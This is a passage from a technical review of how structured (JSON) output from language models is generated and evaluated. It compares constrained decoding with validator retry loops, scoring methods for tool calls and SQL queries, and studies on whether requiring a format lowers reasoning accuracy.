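A developer can let the model write freely, run a validator on the output, and ask again if it fails, instead of constraining the model. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) compared the two approaches on all 9,558 schemas from JSONSchemaBench. In its "verifier loop", the model gets the validator's error messages with each new request. For output C, the message would be that "12 euros" is not a number. The paper also tested plain retries without the messages, and both methods allowed up to five retries.

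| Model and method | Valid at first | Valid at the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, provider's structured output | 50.2% | – | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano, plain retries | 86% | 94% | 4.1 s |
| GPT-5 nano, verifier loop | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, provider's structured output | 77.9% | – | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain retries | 91% | 97% | 3.2 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, verifier loop | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

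The loop reached roughly 95% coverage, compared with about 50% for the weakest constrained decoder. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports that the loop usually adds one to three seconds per schema. Most of the benefit did not depend on the error messages, since both models already had much higher coverage than their providers' constrained modes on the first attempt, and plain retries did nearly as well as retries with error messages. The messages helped on the largest schemas, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's coverage from 87.9% to 94.2% on the hard group and from 87.2% to 93.3% on the ultra group.

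The format failures also cluster on particular schemas, which the model gets wrong repeatedly. If GPT-5 nano had an 86% chance of success on each attempt at every schema, five retries would leave fewer than one schema in 100,000 unsolved, but 6% remained. A developer who estimates the effect of retries from the average parse rate will therefore be too optimistic.

Lee and colleagues give two kinds of reason for constrained decoding's weak results. The engines rely on grammars that can't express every rule in JSON Schema, such as a rule that one field must appear only if another has a certain value. The engines also have practical problems, including tokens that span two parts of the grammar.

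The providers' services seem to have improved. OpenAI's service covered 9% of the hard GitHub schemas in the early-2025 test by Geng and colleagues and 33.4% with GPT-5 nano in this one. Its coverage of the medium schemas rose from 12% to 59.2%. The prompts and models differed, so the comparison is rough, but the old coverage figures are clearly too old to judge an engine by in late 2026.

Lee and colleagues note that their average counts every schema equally, while real use may concentrate on simpler schemas where constrained decoding does better. JSON is also very common in training data, and a model may need a constraint more when it writes a less familiar language. More basically, neither method ensures that the values are correct. Output B, which puts the lecture on the wrong day, passes the validator on the first attempt, so the loop never sends it back.

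### The case for measuring values

Many testers want to drop validity as a goal because it can't catch silent errors like output B. The company .txt makes the same argument, even though its product guarantees validity. It objects that JSONSchemaBench and similar tests don't measure semantic accuracy (whether the contents are right), and proposes comparing an engine's accuracy with the unconstrained model's. It develops Outlines, which did badly on coverage, so it has an interest in a different metric, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. Geng and colleagues did run a small accuracy test of this kind alongside their coverage tests.

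The fullest evidence for this view is the Structured Output Benchmark, which Singh and colleagues at JigsawStack published in April 2026. It reports six measures besides value accuracy. The JSON pass rate is the share of outputs that parse and satisfy the schema. Path recall is the share of expected fields that are present, and structure coverage also penalizes extra fields. Type safety is the share of values with the right type. Faithfulness gives partial credit for values that share words with the reference. Perfect response is the share of objects that match the reference completely.

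The models received every source as text. In the results, "images" means transcripts of scanned documents, "audio" means transcripts of meetings, and "text" means Wikipedia passages. The table shows the model with the best value accuracy on each source.

| Source | Records | Best model | Value accuracy | JSON pass rate | Perfect response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% | 52.6% |
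| Images | 209 | Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 99.5% | 11.3% |
| Audio | 115 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% | under 1% |

On text, GPT-5.4's output satisfied the schema in 99.97% of cases, but fewer than half of its objects were entirely correct. For example, one meeting record has a field for a product's target market. The correct answer from the meeting was 15 to 35 years, but a model returned "25 to 35", which no schema would reject.

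The drop from 83.0% to 23.7% overstates how much worse the models get, though. The models have more to search through, since the meeting transcripts average about 7,400 tokens and the text passages about 900. But the meeting questions ask for things like key decisions and action items, which have many acceptable wordings, and exact matching accepts only one. A model that wrote "First of December" scored zero because the reference had "December 1st".

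Faithfulness is meant to be more lenient than value accuracy, and it gives Gemini-2.5-Flash 46.4% on audio, about twice the model's value accuracy. But because it scores the words two answers share, it can score a wrong answer higher than a right one. For example, "25 to 35" gets 0.57 against "15 to 35 years", while "First of December" gets 0.40 against "December 1st".

Despite its name, value accuracy in this benchmark also depends on structure. On text, a record scores zero if the overlap between the expected and returned fields falls below 0.95. Suppose the reference lists five people with two fields each, and the model returns all five correctly but adds a sixth. Ten of its twelve fields are expected, which gives an overlap of 20/22, or 0.91. By the published formulas, the record scores zero, although all ten reference values are right. The more lenient rule for images and audio would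 give it full marks.

Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the text records had errors in the schema or the reference. They turned off reasoning where they could because they considered extraction mostly a matter of looking things up, so models that reason before answering might do better. Their email addresses are at interfaze.ai, and one of the 21 models is Interfaze-Beta. It came sixth overall, so any bias in its favour did not put it first.

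Enforcing the schema did little to improve value accuracy. The researchers reran three models on the meeting records with the provider enforcing the schema. Gemini-2.5-Flash's pass rate rose from 86.0% to 95.6% and its value accuracy from 23.7% to 27.0%. Surprisingly, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, even though the setting is designed to guarantee validity. The paper does not explain the drop, but the 2,048-token cap on answers could have cut off some long objects. With only 115 records, these differences could be partly due to chance.

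Whether models have "nearly solved" validity depends on the schemas, and both sides are right about the ones they tested. The text schemas here have a median of four properties, while the hard group in JSONSchemaBench starts at 100 fields.

Whether output is valid also depends on the software around the model. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (November 2026) ran one model through six Python setups on five business tasks, including record extraction and database queries. Overall validity was only 68.4%, and the mean quality score was 0.638. PydanticAI, LangGraph and DSPy had almost perfect validity and a mean quality of 0.91 to 0.94, while CrewAI, Agno and a plain setup without a framework did much worse. Even with a model capable of valid output, the wrong library can still cause validity problems in late 2026.

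### Tool calls and database queries

Many structured tasks have no schema score because the tester cares about what the output does. The usual scoring method for tool calls compares syntax trees, which represent the structure of code without its punctuation and spacing. The tree for a tool call has the function name at the top, the argument names below it, and each argument's value below its name. If the model fills in the arguments of the calendar program's add_event tool from the notice, the scorer ignores the order in which it lists them, because two calls that differ only in argument order have the same tree.

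*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method for its public ranking of tool-calling ability. It scales to thousands of functions because the tester never has to run them. *UniACE* (2026) states the ranking's rules in a prompt for a judge model. The function name must match exactly, including capital letters, and so must the argument names and the number of calls. A number written as text can pass if it means the same thing. Under these rules, output A passes and output B fails because of the day. Output C probably fails too, since "12 euros" contains more than a number, though the judge model would decide.

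Other benchmarks vary in how strictly they apply the tree. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes an all-or-nothing rule for tasks with several calls, so one wrong call out of four scores the same as four wrong calls. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of tool use in conversations, gives partial credit for text values based on another model's judgment of how well they agree with the reference, and marks all other values right or wrong. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) reports three levels: whether the JSON parses, whether the calls and argument names are right, and whether everything matches. Outputs B and C would pass the first two levels and fail the third. CallNavi also sends unparseable output to a model for repair before scoring it, which removes some of the format errors that a validity test would count.

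Execution scoring runs the output and compares the result with the reference result. One item in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial version of the same benchmark, asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls when the chance of rolling a six is 60%. The reference call passes n=20, k=5 and p=0.6 to a function that calculates the probability, which is about 0.0013. A model might instead count the rolls that aren't sixes and pass k=15 and p=0.4. The probability is the same, so execution scoring would accept the call, barring a rounding difference in the last digits, while a syntax-tree comparison would reject it.

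The scoring method can change the size of the gap between two models. IBM's *Granite Code Models* (2024) used both methods on this benchmark. Its 8-billion-parameter model beat CodeLlama-7B by 22% when scored on syntax trees and by 14% when scored on execution. Both models are far behind current ones, but the same scoring issue applies to any model.

For database queries, execution scoring is the natural choice, because SQL, the standard query language, offers many ways to ask the same question. Suppose the museum keeps this table of lectures:

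| speaker | day | price_eur |
|---|---|---|
| Osei | Thursday | 12 |
| Lind | Thursday | 0 |
| Marsh | Tuesday | 12 |

Suppose someone asks how many Thursday lectures charge for entry. The reference query counts the rows where the day is Thursday and the price is above 0, and it returns 1. If a model writes the same conditions in a different order, a text comparison would mark its query wrong, but execution scoring, which compares the query results, marks it right. Execution scoring also accepts a query that counts the Thursday rows where the price is at least 12, because it returns 1 too, even though it would miss a lecture that costs 5 euros. Testers can catch these accidental matches by running each query on several versions of the table with different contents.

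### The museum notice under each metric

The three outputs from the museum example score as follows.

| Metric | Output A | Output B (wrong day) | Output C (price as text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact match of the whole object | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value accuracy, zero if invalid | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Value accuracy, ignoring validity | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Suppose two models each process ten notices. Model X gives four outputs like A and six like B. Model Y gives eight like A and two like C.

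| Metric | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validity | 100% | 80% |
| Exact match | 40% | 80% |
| Value accuracy, zero if invalid | 85% | 80% |
| Value accuracy, ignoring validity | 85% | 95% |

Model X produces valid output more often, but Model Y scores much higher on exact match. Model X has higher value accuracy when invalid output scores zero, and Model Y has higher value accuracy when invalid output isn't penalized.

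Which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the two views of validity differ largely in what they assume about this. For every ten notices, Model X puts six wrong events in the calendar, and Model Y produces two errors that the program can detect. If a wrong event does harm w and an invalid output does harm v, the average harm per notice is 0.6w for Model X and 0.2v for Model Y. Model Y is therefore better unless an invalid output does more than three times as much harm as a wrong event. That could be true if one invalid output stops an overnight job, but it is unlikely if the program can ask again.

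None of the standard scores directly counts Model X's six wrong events. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) measures such errors with its "wrong-valid-schema rate", the share of outputs that satisfy the schema but fail the check on their contents. Ahmed and colleagues show why this rate is worth reporting separately. Their pizza-ordering model got 85.8% of orders exactly right in the dataset's bracketed notation and 87.5% in plain words, a difference too small to separate from noise. But 10.3% of the bracketed orders were silently wrong, compared with 4.5% of those in plain words.

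The ranking of large general models also depends on the metric. On the text records of Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 beats Gemini-2.5-Flash on validity (99.9% to 98.3%) and narrowly on value accuracy (82.5% to 82.2%). Gemini-2.5-Flash produces more perfect responses (51.5% to 48.6%). Subtracting perfect responses from valid ones shows that 51.3% of GPT-5.4's objects and 46.8% of Gemini's satisfy the schema but differ from the reference. Some of those differences are harmless, such as "United States" for "American", and the published scores don't show how many.

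## The case that asking for structure lowers accuracy

A model that returns JSON has to solve the problem and write valid JSON in the same stream of tokens. Many researchers argue that these two jobs compete, so a score under a required format understates what the model can do. They measure the effect by testing the same model with and without the format:

format cost = freeform accuracy − accuracy when a format is required.

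A freeform answer is ordinary text with no required format. If a model solves 80 of 100 problems in freeform text and 65 in JSON, its accuracy is 15 percentage points lower in JSON. In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues call this difference the "format tax". A negative tax means that the format helped.

A format can lower accuracy by leaving the model no room to write out its reasoning before the answer. Even with enough room, it can make the reasoning worse, because the model has to keep brackets, quotation marks and field names in order while it reasons. Adding a reasoning field solves the first problem but not the second, so it matters which one caused the drop in accuracy in an experiment.

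### From freeform text to JSON mode

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, started the current debate by testing five models, without worked examples, at four levels of strictness:

- Freeform: the model reasons in ordinary text and then answers.
- Converted: the model answers in ordinary text, and a second request tells it to convert the answer into the format.
- Requested: the prompt asks for JSON, or for XML or YAML, two other notations for labelled data, and shows the fields.
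- JSON mode: the provider's software also enforces valid JSON.

The object had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Tam and colleagues wrote three versions of each task description and three of each format description, and averaged the scores over the nine combinations. They used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answers, because simple pattern matching missed many of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo's freeform answers scored 43.7% when the parser searched for "The final answer is" and 75.5% when Claude 3 Haiku extracted the answers.

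The table gives per cent accuracy on two reasoning tasks for freeform answers, requested JSON and JSON mode, in that order. The paper has JSON-mode scores for only three of the models.

| Model | GSM8K | Last Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 / 89.2 / 47.8 | 65.4 / 77.0 / 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 / 49.3 / 29.9 | 56.7 / 25.2 / 1.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 / 23.4 / – | 57.7 / 56.7 / – |
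| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 / 48.9 / 65.4 | 70.1 / 28.0 / 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 / 84.2 / – | 56.8 / 39.0 / – |

When asked for JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B scored more than 25 points lower on both GSM8K and Last Letter. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost nothing on GSM8K and gained almost 12 points on Last Letter. Most models scored nearly as well as in freeform when they answered freely and converted the answer afterwards, though Llama 3 8B made some mistakes in the conversion. On a third reasoning task, tracking objects through a series of swaps, only Llama 3 8B lost accuracy when asked for JSON, and Claude 3 Haiku gained 13 points.

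Tam and colleagues conclude that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more, but their own results only partly support this. Llama 3 8B did better on GSM8K in JSON mode than when the prompt only asked for JSON. In a later test, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.6% on GSM8K in freeform text, 87.2% when the prompt asked for JSON, 87.0% in JSON mode and 91.7% when OpenAI's software enforced a full schema. The enforced schema is the strictest of these settings, yet it beat JSON mode on all three reasoning tasks.

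Claude 3 Haiku's 63-point loss on GSM8K depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The standard deviation of its score across the nine prompts was 22.8 points, and when the prompt asked for JSON without listing any fields, the model scored 87.0%, slightly above its freeform score of 86.5%. On this task, 60% of its JSON answers did not parse. If all of those scored zero, the model got about 59% of its readable answers right, which is 28 points below its freeform score instead of 63. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors are not the main cause of the losses in general. This is clearly true for Llama 3 8B on Last Letter, which lost 42 points although only 0.15% of its JSON answers failed to parse.

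*Constrained Decoding* tests eleven open models and attributes gaps of this kind mainly to differences between the prompts. The five models Tam and colleagues tested also date from 2024 or earlier, and their paper lists the absence of larger models as a limitation.

### Gains on classification

The same study found that formats can help. In DDXPlus, a model reads a patient's profile and picks one of 49 diseases. All five models did better when asked for JSON. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 41.6% to 60.3%, and to 84.9% in JSON mode. Gemma 2 9B rose from 22.9% to 53.0%. Results on the other classification tasks were mixed. On MultiFin, a test of categorizing financial texts, asking for JSON changed every model's score by less than three points. On a test of classifying passages by type of stereotype, asking for JSON lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 65.3% to 39.5%, but JSON mode raised it to 74.6%.

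Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps on DDXPlus because freeform responses wander and cause parsing errors. They also suggest that it narrows the possible answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because JSON mode does not limit a field to a list of diseases. The first explanation seems more likely. If it is right, the low freeform scores partly reflect how the models phrased their diagnoses, and JSON mode makes answers easier to parse more than it improves medical judgement.

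Schall and de Melo's later tests, described below, also included multiple choice. Models were scored by comparing the probabilities they gave to each option, with or without the opening of a JSON object before it. Most models' MMLU scores barely changed, but the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B fell from 54.4% to 41.0%.

### Formats that leave no room for reasoning

The near-zero scores on Last Letter in JSON mode have a simple cause, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In every one of its JSON-mode responses on this task, the model wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field. Suppose the words are Ada, Ben, Carl and Dora:

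```
{"reason": "Ada ends in a, Ben in n, Carl in l, Dora in a.", "answer": "anla"}
{"answer": "aner", "reason": "Ada ends in a, Ben in n, Carl in l, Dora in a."}
```

In the first object, the model works out each letter and then copies the results. In the second, it has to give all four letters before it has worked out any of them in writing, and even perfect reasoning afterward can't change what it has already written. JSON mode doesn't enforce field order, so it didn't prevent this.

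In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument that, for formats that allow only a finite list of final answers, this kind of accuracy loss does not depend on the weakness of any particular model.

A model might be asked whether a visitor can get from room s to room t in a museum where every door is one-way. The answer is yes or no, so a grammar that allows only final answers leaves the model one token to write.

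1. Each answer on a finite list has a limited length, so the number of tokens the model may write does not grow with the size of the museum.
2. Earlier theorists proved that a model with a fixed number of layers can compute one token with no more power than a threshold circuit of fixed depth. Such a circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, and its number of layers stays the same however long the input is. Theorists call the class of problems these circuits can solve TC⁰. (The result assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows with the logarithm of the input length.)
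3. The constrained model can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰.
4. The museum question, which theorists call st-connectivity, is among the hardest problems in a class named NL. Most theorists believe that NL is not the same as TC⁰. If they are right, no model with a fixed number of layers can answer the question correctly for museums of every size.
5. If a model may write intermediate steps, the limit disappears. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is a language model that can imitate it by writing one token per step. One such model could list the rooms a visitor can reach, one after another, until it finds t or runs out of rooms.

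The cure follows from the last step. Banerjee and colleagues replace the original grammar G with a larger one,

$$G_a \rightarrow R\,G,$$

where R allows reasoning text and G still governs the final answer. They prove that a suitable model constrained by the larger grammar can again imitate any Turing machine, and the part of its output that the software reads is still valid.

The proof has a narrow scope, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge. It applies to finite lists of answers, so it excludes schemas with an open text field, which allow infinitely many. The museum-notice schema is one example, because the speaker's name can be any string. A schema with a reasoning field is another, and that field does the job of R. The proof is also about problems of unlimited size, so it doesn't predict how many points a given model will lose on a given benchmark. The limit isn't specific to constrained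 decoding, since a model that follows an instruction to write only "yes" or "no" faces it too.

Banerjee and colleagues' decoding method, also named CRANE, implements the larger grammar. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, such as `<<`, and the constraint then applies until the closing marker. They tested nine open models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems with variables in place of numbers. Each answer is a formula, and a solver checks whether it is equivalent to the reference. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the mean over the nine models in the last column.

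| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | QwQ-32B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform, no reasoning | 27 | 37 | 27.0 |
| Constrained from the start | 29 | 38 | 28.3 |
| Freeform with reasoning | 29 | 43 | 31.6 |
| CRANE | 38 | 46 | 36.7 |

Constrained models did slightly better than models that answered freely without reasoning, but worse than models that reasoned first, by only about three points on average. So the constraint did harm by removing the reasoning, and these averages show no sign of further harm. CRANE probably beats freeform reasoning in part because it prevents broken formulas. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 94% of the formulas were valid under CRANE, compared with 82% under freeform reasoning.

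A second test supports this reading. Three models translated 203 reasoning problems into formal logic under a grammar that allowed reasoning inside comments. The theory predicts no loss when the grammar leaves room for reasoning, and all three models scored higher with the constraint than with freeform reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 39.4% constrained and 32.0% unconstrained, and CRANE raised its score to 46.3%. Neither test was zero-shot, since the prompts contained eight worked examples for the maths and two for the logic.

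Newer models show the same effect with no examples in the prompt. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested GPT-4o on MATH-Hard, a sample of 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition maths set. GPT-4o scored 56.3% in freeform text, 17.0% when the prompt asked for an object with only an answer field, and 58.7% when a reasoning field came before the answer. Tool calls can also lower accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in freeform text but 10% when forced to reply with a tool call, because it wrote the call without any working before it. When GPT-4o could choose whether to call the tool, it wrote out its working and then called the tool in 70 of 100 answers, and scored 57%.

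Several methods now separate the reasoning from the format. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model reasons in ordinary text and the constraint applies only to the final answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, the model drafts an answer without restrictions and then converts it into the required format. A model that reasons in hidden text before it answers gets much the same benefit if the constraint applies only to the visible answer.

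### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Some researchers argue that a constraint also lowers accuracy by pushing a model away from its natural phrasing. Schall and de Melo (2025) tested this in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* on eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and six were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests.

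The main test was SQuAD, in which a model answers a question from a passage. Each prompt included nine worked examples, and constrained models had to write an object with a single field, "answer". An output counted as right if it contained the correct words from the passage. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first unconstrained and then constrained.

| Family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
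|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 → 59.6 | 75.1 → 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7 → 71.5 | 81.1 → 73.7 |
| DeepSeek | 75.9 → 53.3 | 68.2 → 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4 → 58.1 | 67.6 → 57.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 72.0 → 38.0 | 59.4 → 50.6 |
| Phi-3 | – | 72.8 → 63.2 |

In Schall and de Melo's tests, constraints lowered the accuracy of all six instruction-tuned models, by 8 points on average. Two of the five base models gained accuracy, but the other three lost so much that the base-model average fell by 10 points. Schall and de Melo conclude that constraints often help base models and frequently hurt instruction-tuned ones, although the base models lost more on average.

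The scoring rule may explain some of the losses. A freeform answer could run to 64 tokens and counted as right if the correct words appeared anywhere in it, so a long answer had more chances to match than a short JSON field. Base models tend to keep writing, so their scores could fall the most under JSON.

The constraint lowered the scores of all six instruction-tuned models on IFEval, a zero-shot test of whether a model obeys instructions such as avoiding a punctuation mark. Llama's score fell from 84.1% to 52.6%. Some of this loss probably occurred because a JSON wrapper can itself break an instruction about punctuation or layout. On FActScore, a zero-shot test that measures what share of the facts in a short biography are correct, five of the six models scored higher with the constraint. Llama's score rose from 36.4% to 46.7%, but it also stated fewer than half as many facts, which gave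 it fewer chances to be wrong.

To explain the losses, Schall and de Melo took the SQuAD questions that a model got right without a constraint and wrong with one. They compared the probability of the first token of the freeform answer with that of the first token inside the JSON answer field. The JSON token had the lower probability, and they infer that the constraint forces models into wording they are less confident about. Two problems weaken this comparison. The first token of a freeform answer is often a word like "The", which is easy to predict and has little to do with whether the answer is right. The selected questions are also ones where the JSON answer was wrong, and models tend to assign lower probability to wrong answers.

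Schall and de Melo also added a "thinking" field before the answer, which should help if the models lacked room to reason. All eleven models got worse. Phi-3 fell from 63.2% to 36.8% and the instruction-tuned Mistral from 73.7% to 37.3%. Schall and de Melo suggest that reasoning and keeping to the format at the same time was too much for models of this size. A simpler possibility is that the models ran out of tokens. The limit on SQuAD was 64 tokens, and they don't mention raising it for this experiment. A two-sentence explanation could use up most of that and leave no room for the answer. Finding the answer in a short passage also takes little reasoning, so a thinking field could not help much.

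### A long schema and a matched prose prompt

Fan's study of June 2026 is the most careful attempt to show that formatting competes with reasoning, and it uses much more recent models. Fan, of Tianjin Normal University, points out that a prompt with a schema is also a longer and more detailed prompt. A loss could therefore come from the extra instructions and not from JSON. To separate the two, Fan wrote three prompts for the same problems, all without worked examples:

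- a short prompt of 82 characters that asks the model to think step by step and give a number
- a JSON prompt of 1,774 characters
- a prose prompt of 1,280 characters that asks for the same analysis as the JSON prompt, under plain headings and without a format to obey

The table gives accuracy on MATH-Hard in per cent, as the mean of three runs.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
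| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | – | 44.0 |

Sonnet's score did not depend on the prompt. Haiku lost 8 points when it had to write the detailed analysis in prose and another 28 when it had to write it as JSON. GPT-4o-mini lost about 9 points and then another 19. An XML version of the schema lowered scores about as much as the JSON version. On GSM8K, which is easy for all four models, JSON changed no score by more than 4 points.

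Fan's explanation is "capacity competition". Writing JSON requires a model to track open brackets, field order, data types and quotation marks with the same process that does the maths. A model with capacity to spare can manage both, but a model near its limit starts to drop reasoning steps. Fan's advice is to "think first, format later".

The schema in this experiment is unusual, and few developers would need one like it to get a single number. The model must restate the problem, classify it, rate its difficulty and describe the relationships between the quantities. It then lists every known value with its unit and role, the operations it will need, and potential pitfalls. Each step of the solution has seven fields, including a separate check, and the object ends with a sanity check, an alternative method and a list of edge cases. The same number may appear in the list of known values, in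 the expression for a step and in that step's list of inputs.

Fan also tried shorter schemas. The light schema had a reasoning field and an answer field, and the medium schema added a list of steps. The scores for these schemas come from a separate set of runs, so the freeform scores differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Freeform | Light (117 characters) | Medium (177) | Long (1,774) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
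| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

No model lost a full point with the light schema, and only GPT-4o-mini lost more than 2 points with the medium one. For the other three models, JSON itself lowered accuracy little or not at all, and the losses came with the long schema. *The Format Tax* similarly found that Haiku 4.5 scored 91.8% on 500 competition maths problems in freeform text and about a point higher when the prompt requested JSON.

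The evidence that formatting afterwards helps has a related weakness. Fan told the models to solve each problem in ordinary text and then rewrite the solution as JSON in the same response. Haiku scored 82.0%, compared with 54.3% when it used the long schema from the start, and GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7%, compared with 37.4%. But the final JSON object had only three top-level fields, so Fan had changed the size of the schema as well as when the models wrote the JSON. The light schema, with no separate reasoning phase, did at least as well for Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

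### The token limit

Much of Haiku's loss has nothing to do with reasoning. Fan limited each response to 2,048 tokens, and with the long schema 49 of Haiku's 100 answers hit that limit. Of those 49, 45 were wrong. Haiku got 53 problems right in that run, so it must have solved about 49 of the 51 problems on which it finished writing. Fan then raised the limit:

| Limit | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
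|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 49% | 52.5% |
| 4,096 tokens | 9% | 81.7% |
| 8,192 tokens | 2% | 84.0% |

The accuracy loss from the format fell from 36.2 points to 4.7, so about 87% of the original loss came from the limit. The remaining 4.7 points are not much larger than the ±3.4-point uncertainty Fan gives for the score.

This also undermines the prose control for Haiku. With enough tokens, Haiku scored higher in JSON (84.0%) than it had in detailed prose (80.7%). A fair comparison would also need the prose prompt run at the higher token limit, and Fan doesn't report that result.

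Fan writes that every answer parsed and that the differences in accuracy reflect genuine reasoning errors. But when the scorer found no complete JSON object, it took the last number in the answer. If the limit cut off an answer halfway through a calculation, the scorer therefore still took a number, usually a wrong one, and the answer counted as a reasoning error. Fan also classified 35 problems that Haiku solved in freeform text but failed with the long schema, labelling 20 as omitted reasoning. Those labels are consistent with a model skipping steps to fill in fields, but an answer cut off midway would look much the same.

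GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence for competition. None of its answers hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. It still scored 19 points lower in JSON than in the matched prose.

### Whether spare capacity explains the losses

If a model's spare capacity determines how much accuracy it loses to format requirements, that capacity should be measurable before the test. Fan first measures it by accuracy on MATH-Hard under the short prompt. By that measure, Haiku (88.7%) and Sonnet (89.3%) have nearly the same capacity, yet one lost 36 points and the other less than one. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also don't fit, because GPT-4o had the lower freeform score (56.2% versus 62.3%) but lost 12 points while GPT-4o-mini lost 28.

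Fan acknowledges that accuracy alone doesn't predict the loss and proposes a second measure, the number of tokens a model needs. On the 77 problems that both Claude models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Across models and benchmarks, higher token use went with a larger loss under JSON. But a model that writes long solutions is also more likely to hit a token limit when a schema makes its answers even longer. For Haiku, the measure may therefore reflect truncated answers more than limited capacity.

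Across the four models and four hard benchmarks, Fan finds a moderate correlation of 0.50 between the format's effect and a model's average accuracy on the other benchmarks, with weaker models losing more. Replacing Haiku's loss on MATH-Hard with the 4.7 points that remain under the higher token limit raises the correlation to 0.67, so the lower limit had obscured part of the pattern. But the correlation covers only 16 pairs of model and benchmark, which leaves plenty of room for other causes, including the type of task. On MMLU-Pro, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the long schema raised Haiku's score by 15 points in law and lowered it by 13 in physics. Fan suggests that going through the options one by one helps with legal questions but interferes with derivations.

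The Sonnet result is also less reliable than it looks in the table. When Fan later reran Sonnet with the long schema, it scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model. Even if that is right, the drop is evidence that a long schema can lower Sonnet's score by about 30 points under some conditions. The difference between the two Claude models may therefore come as much from the provider's settings as from the models themselves.

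### The strongest model tested

Fan's last experiments test the claim that leading models no longer lose accuracy when asked for structured output. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 133 problems from AIME, a demanding US school maths competition, and its accuracy fell from 96.2% in freeform text to 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in freeform text and three only in JSON, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time (p = 0.092). On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by 4.0 points, which could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.169).

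Pooling the two tests gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the results. Fan also ran 500 maths problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which Opus scored 28.8% in freeform text. Opus solved 41 problems only in freeform text and 40 only in JSON. Adding these to the pool raises p to 0.17. Fan argues that most of the problems were too hard for Opus in any format, which would hide a loss of accuracy from JSON. Still, this was the largest of the three tests, and it showed no such loss.

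With extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before its visible answer, Opus scored 94.7% on AIME in JSON. Fan puts the remaining drop in accuracy at 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.27). Many leading models of late 2026 reason this way, so the AIME result without extended thinking probably overstates how much accuracy they would lose with a simple schema. The more relevant risks for these models are a token limit that has to cover both the thinking and a long JSON object, and a setting that forces an answer before any thinking.

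## The case that unequal comparisons cause the loss

In most experiments where JSON lowered accuracy, the prompt changed along with the format, and often the parser or the room for reasoning did too. Some researchers argue that these other changes caused the losses. They say a fair test keeps the prompt, the expected format and the parser the same, and changes only whether software enforces the format. They argue that in such tests enforcement does no harm and often helps.

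### Kurt's reply to Tam and colleagues

Kurt developed this argument in *Say What You Mean*, a reply to Tam and colleagues that .txt published in November 2024. The company sells structured generation, so it had a commercial reason to reply, but it also released its code, which others have rerun.

Kurt went through the saved records of the original experiments and found the prompt behind one of the worst JSON-mode scores, Llama 3 8B's on Last Letter. The prompt described the task, asked the model to think step by step, and added "You must use the tool". It didn't mention JSON, name a tool or list any fields. Kurt suggests checking whether a reasonably well-informed person could answer correctly from the prompt alone, and this one fails because nobody could have guessed the expected object from it.

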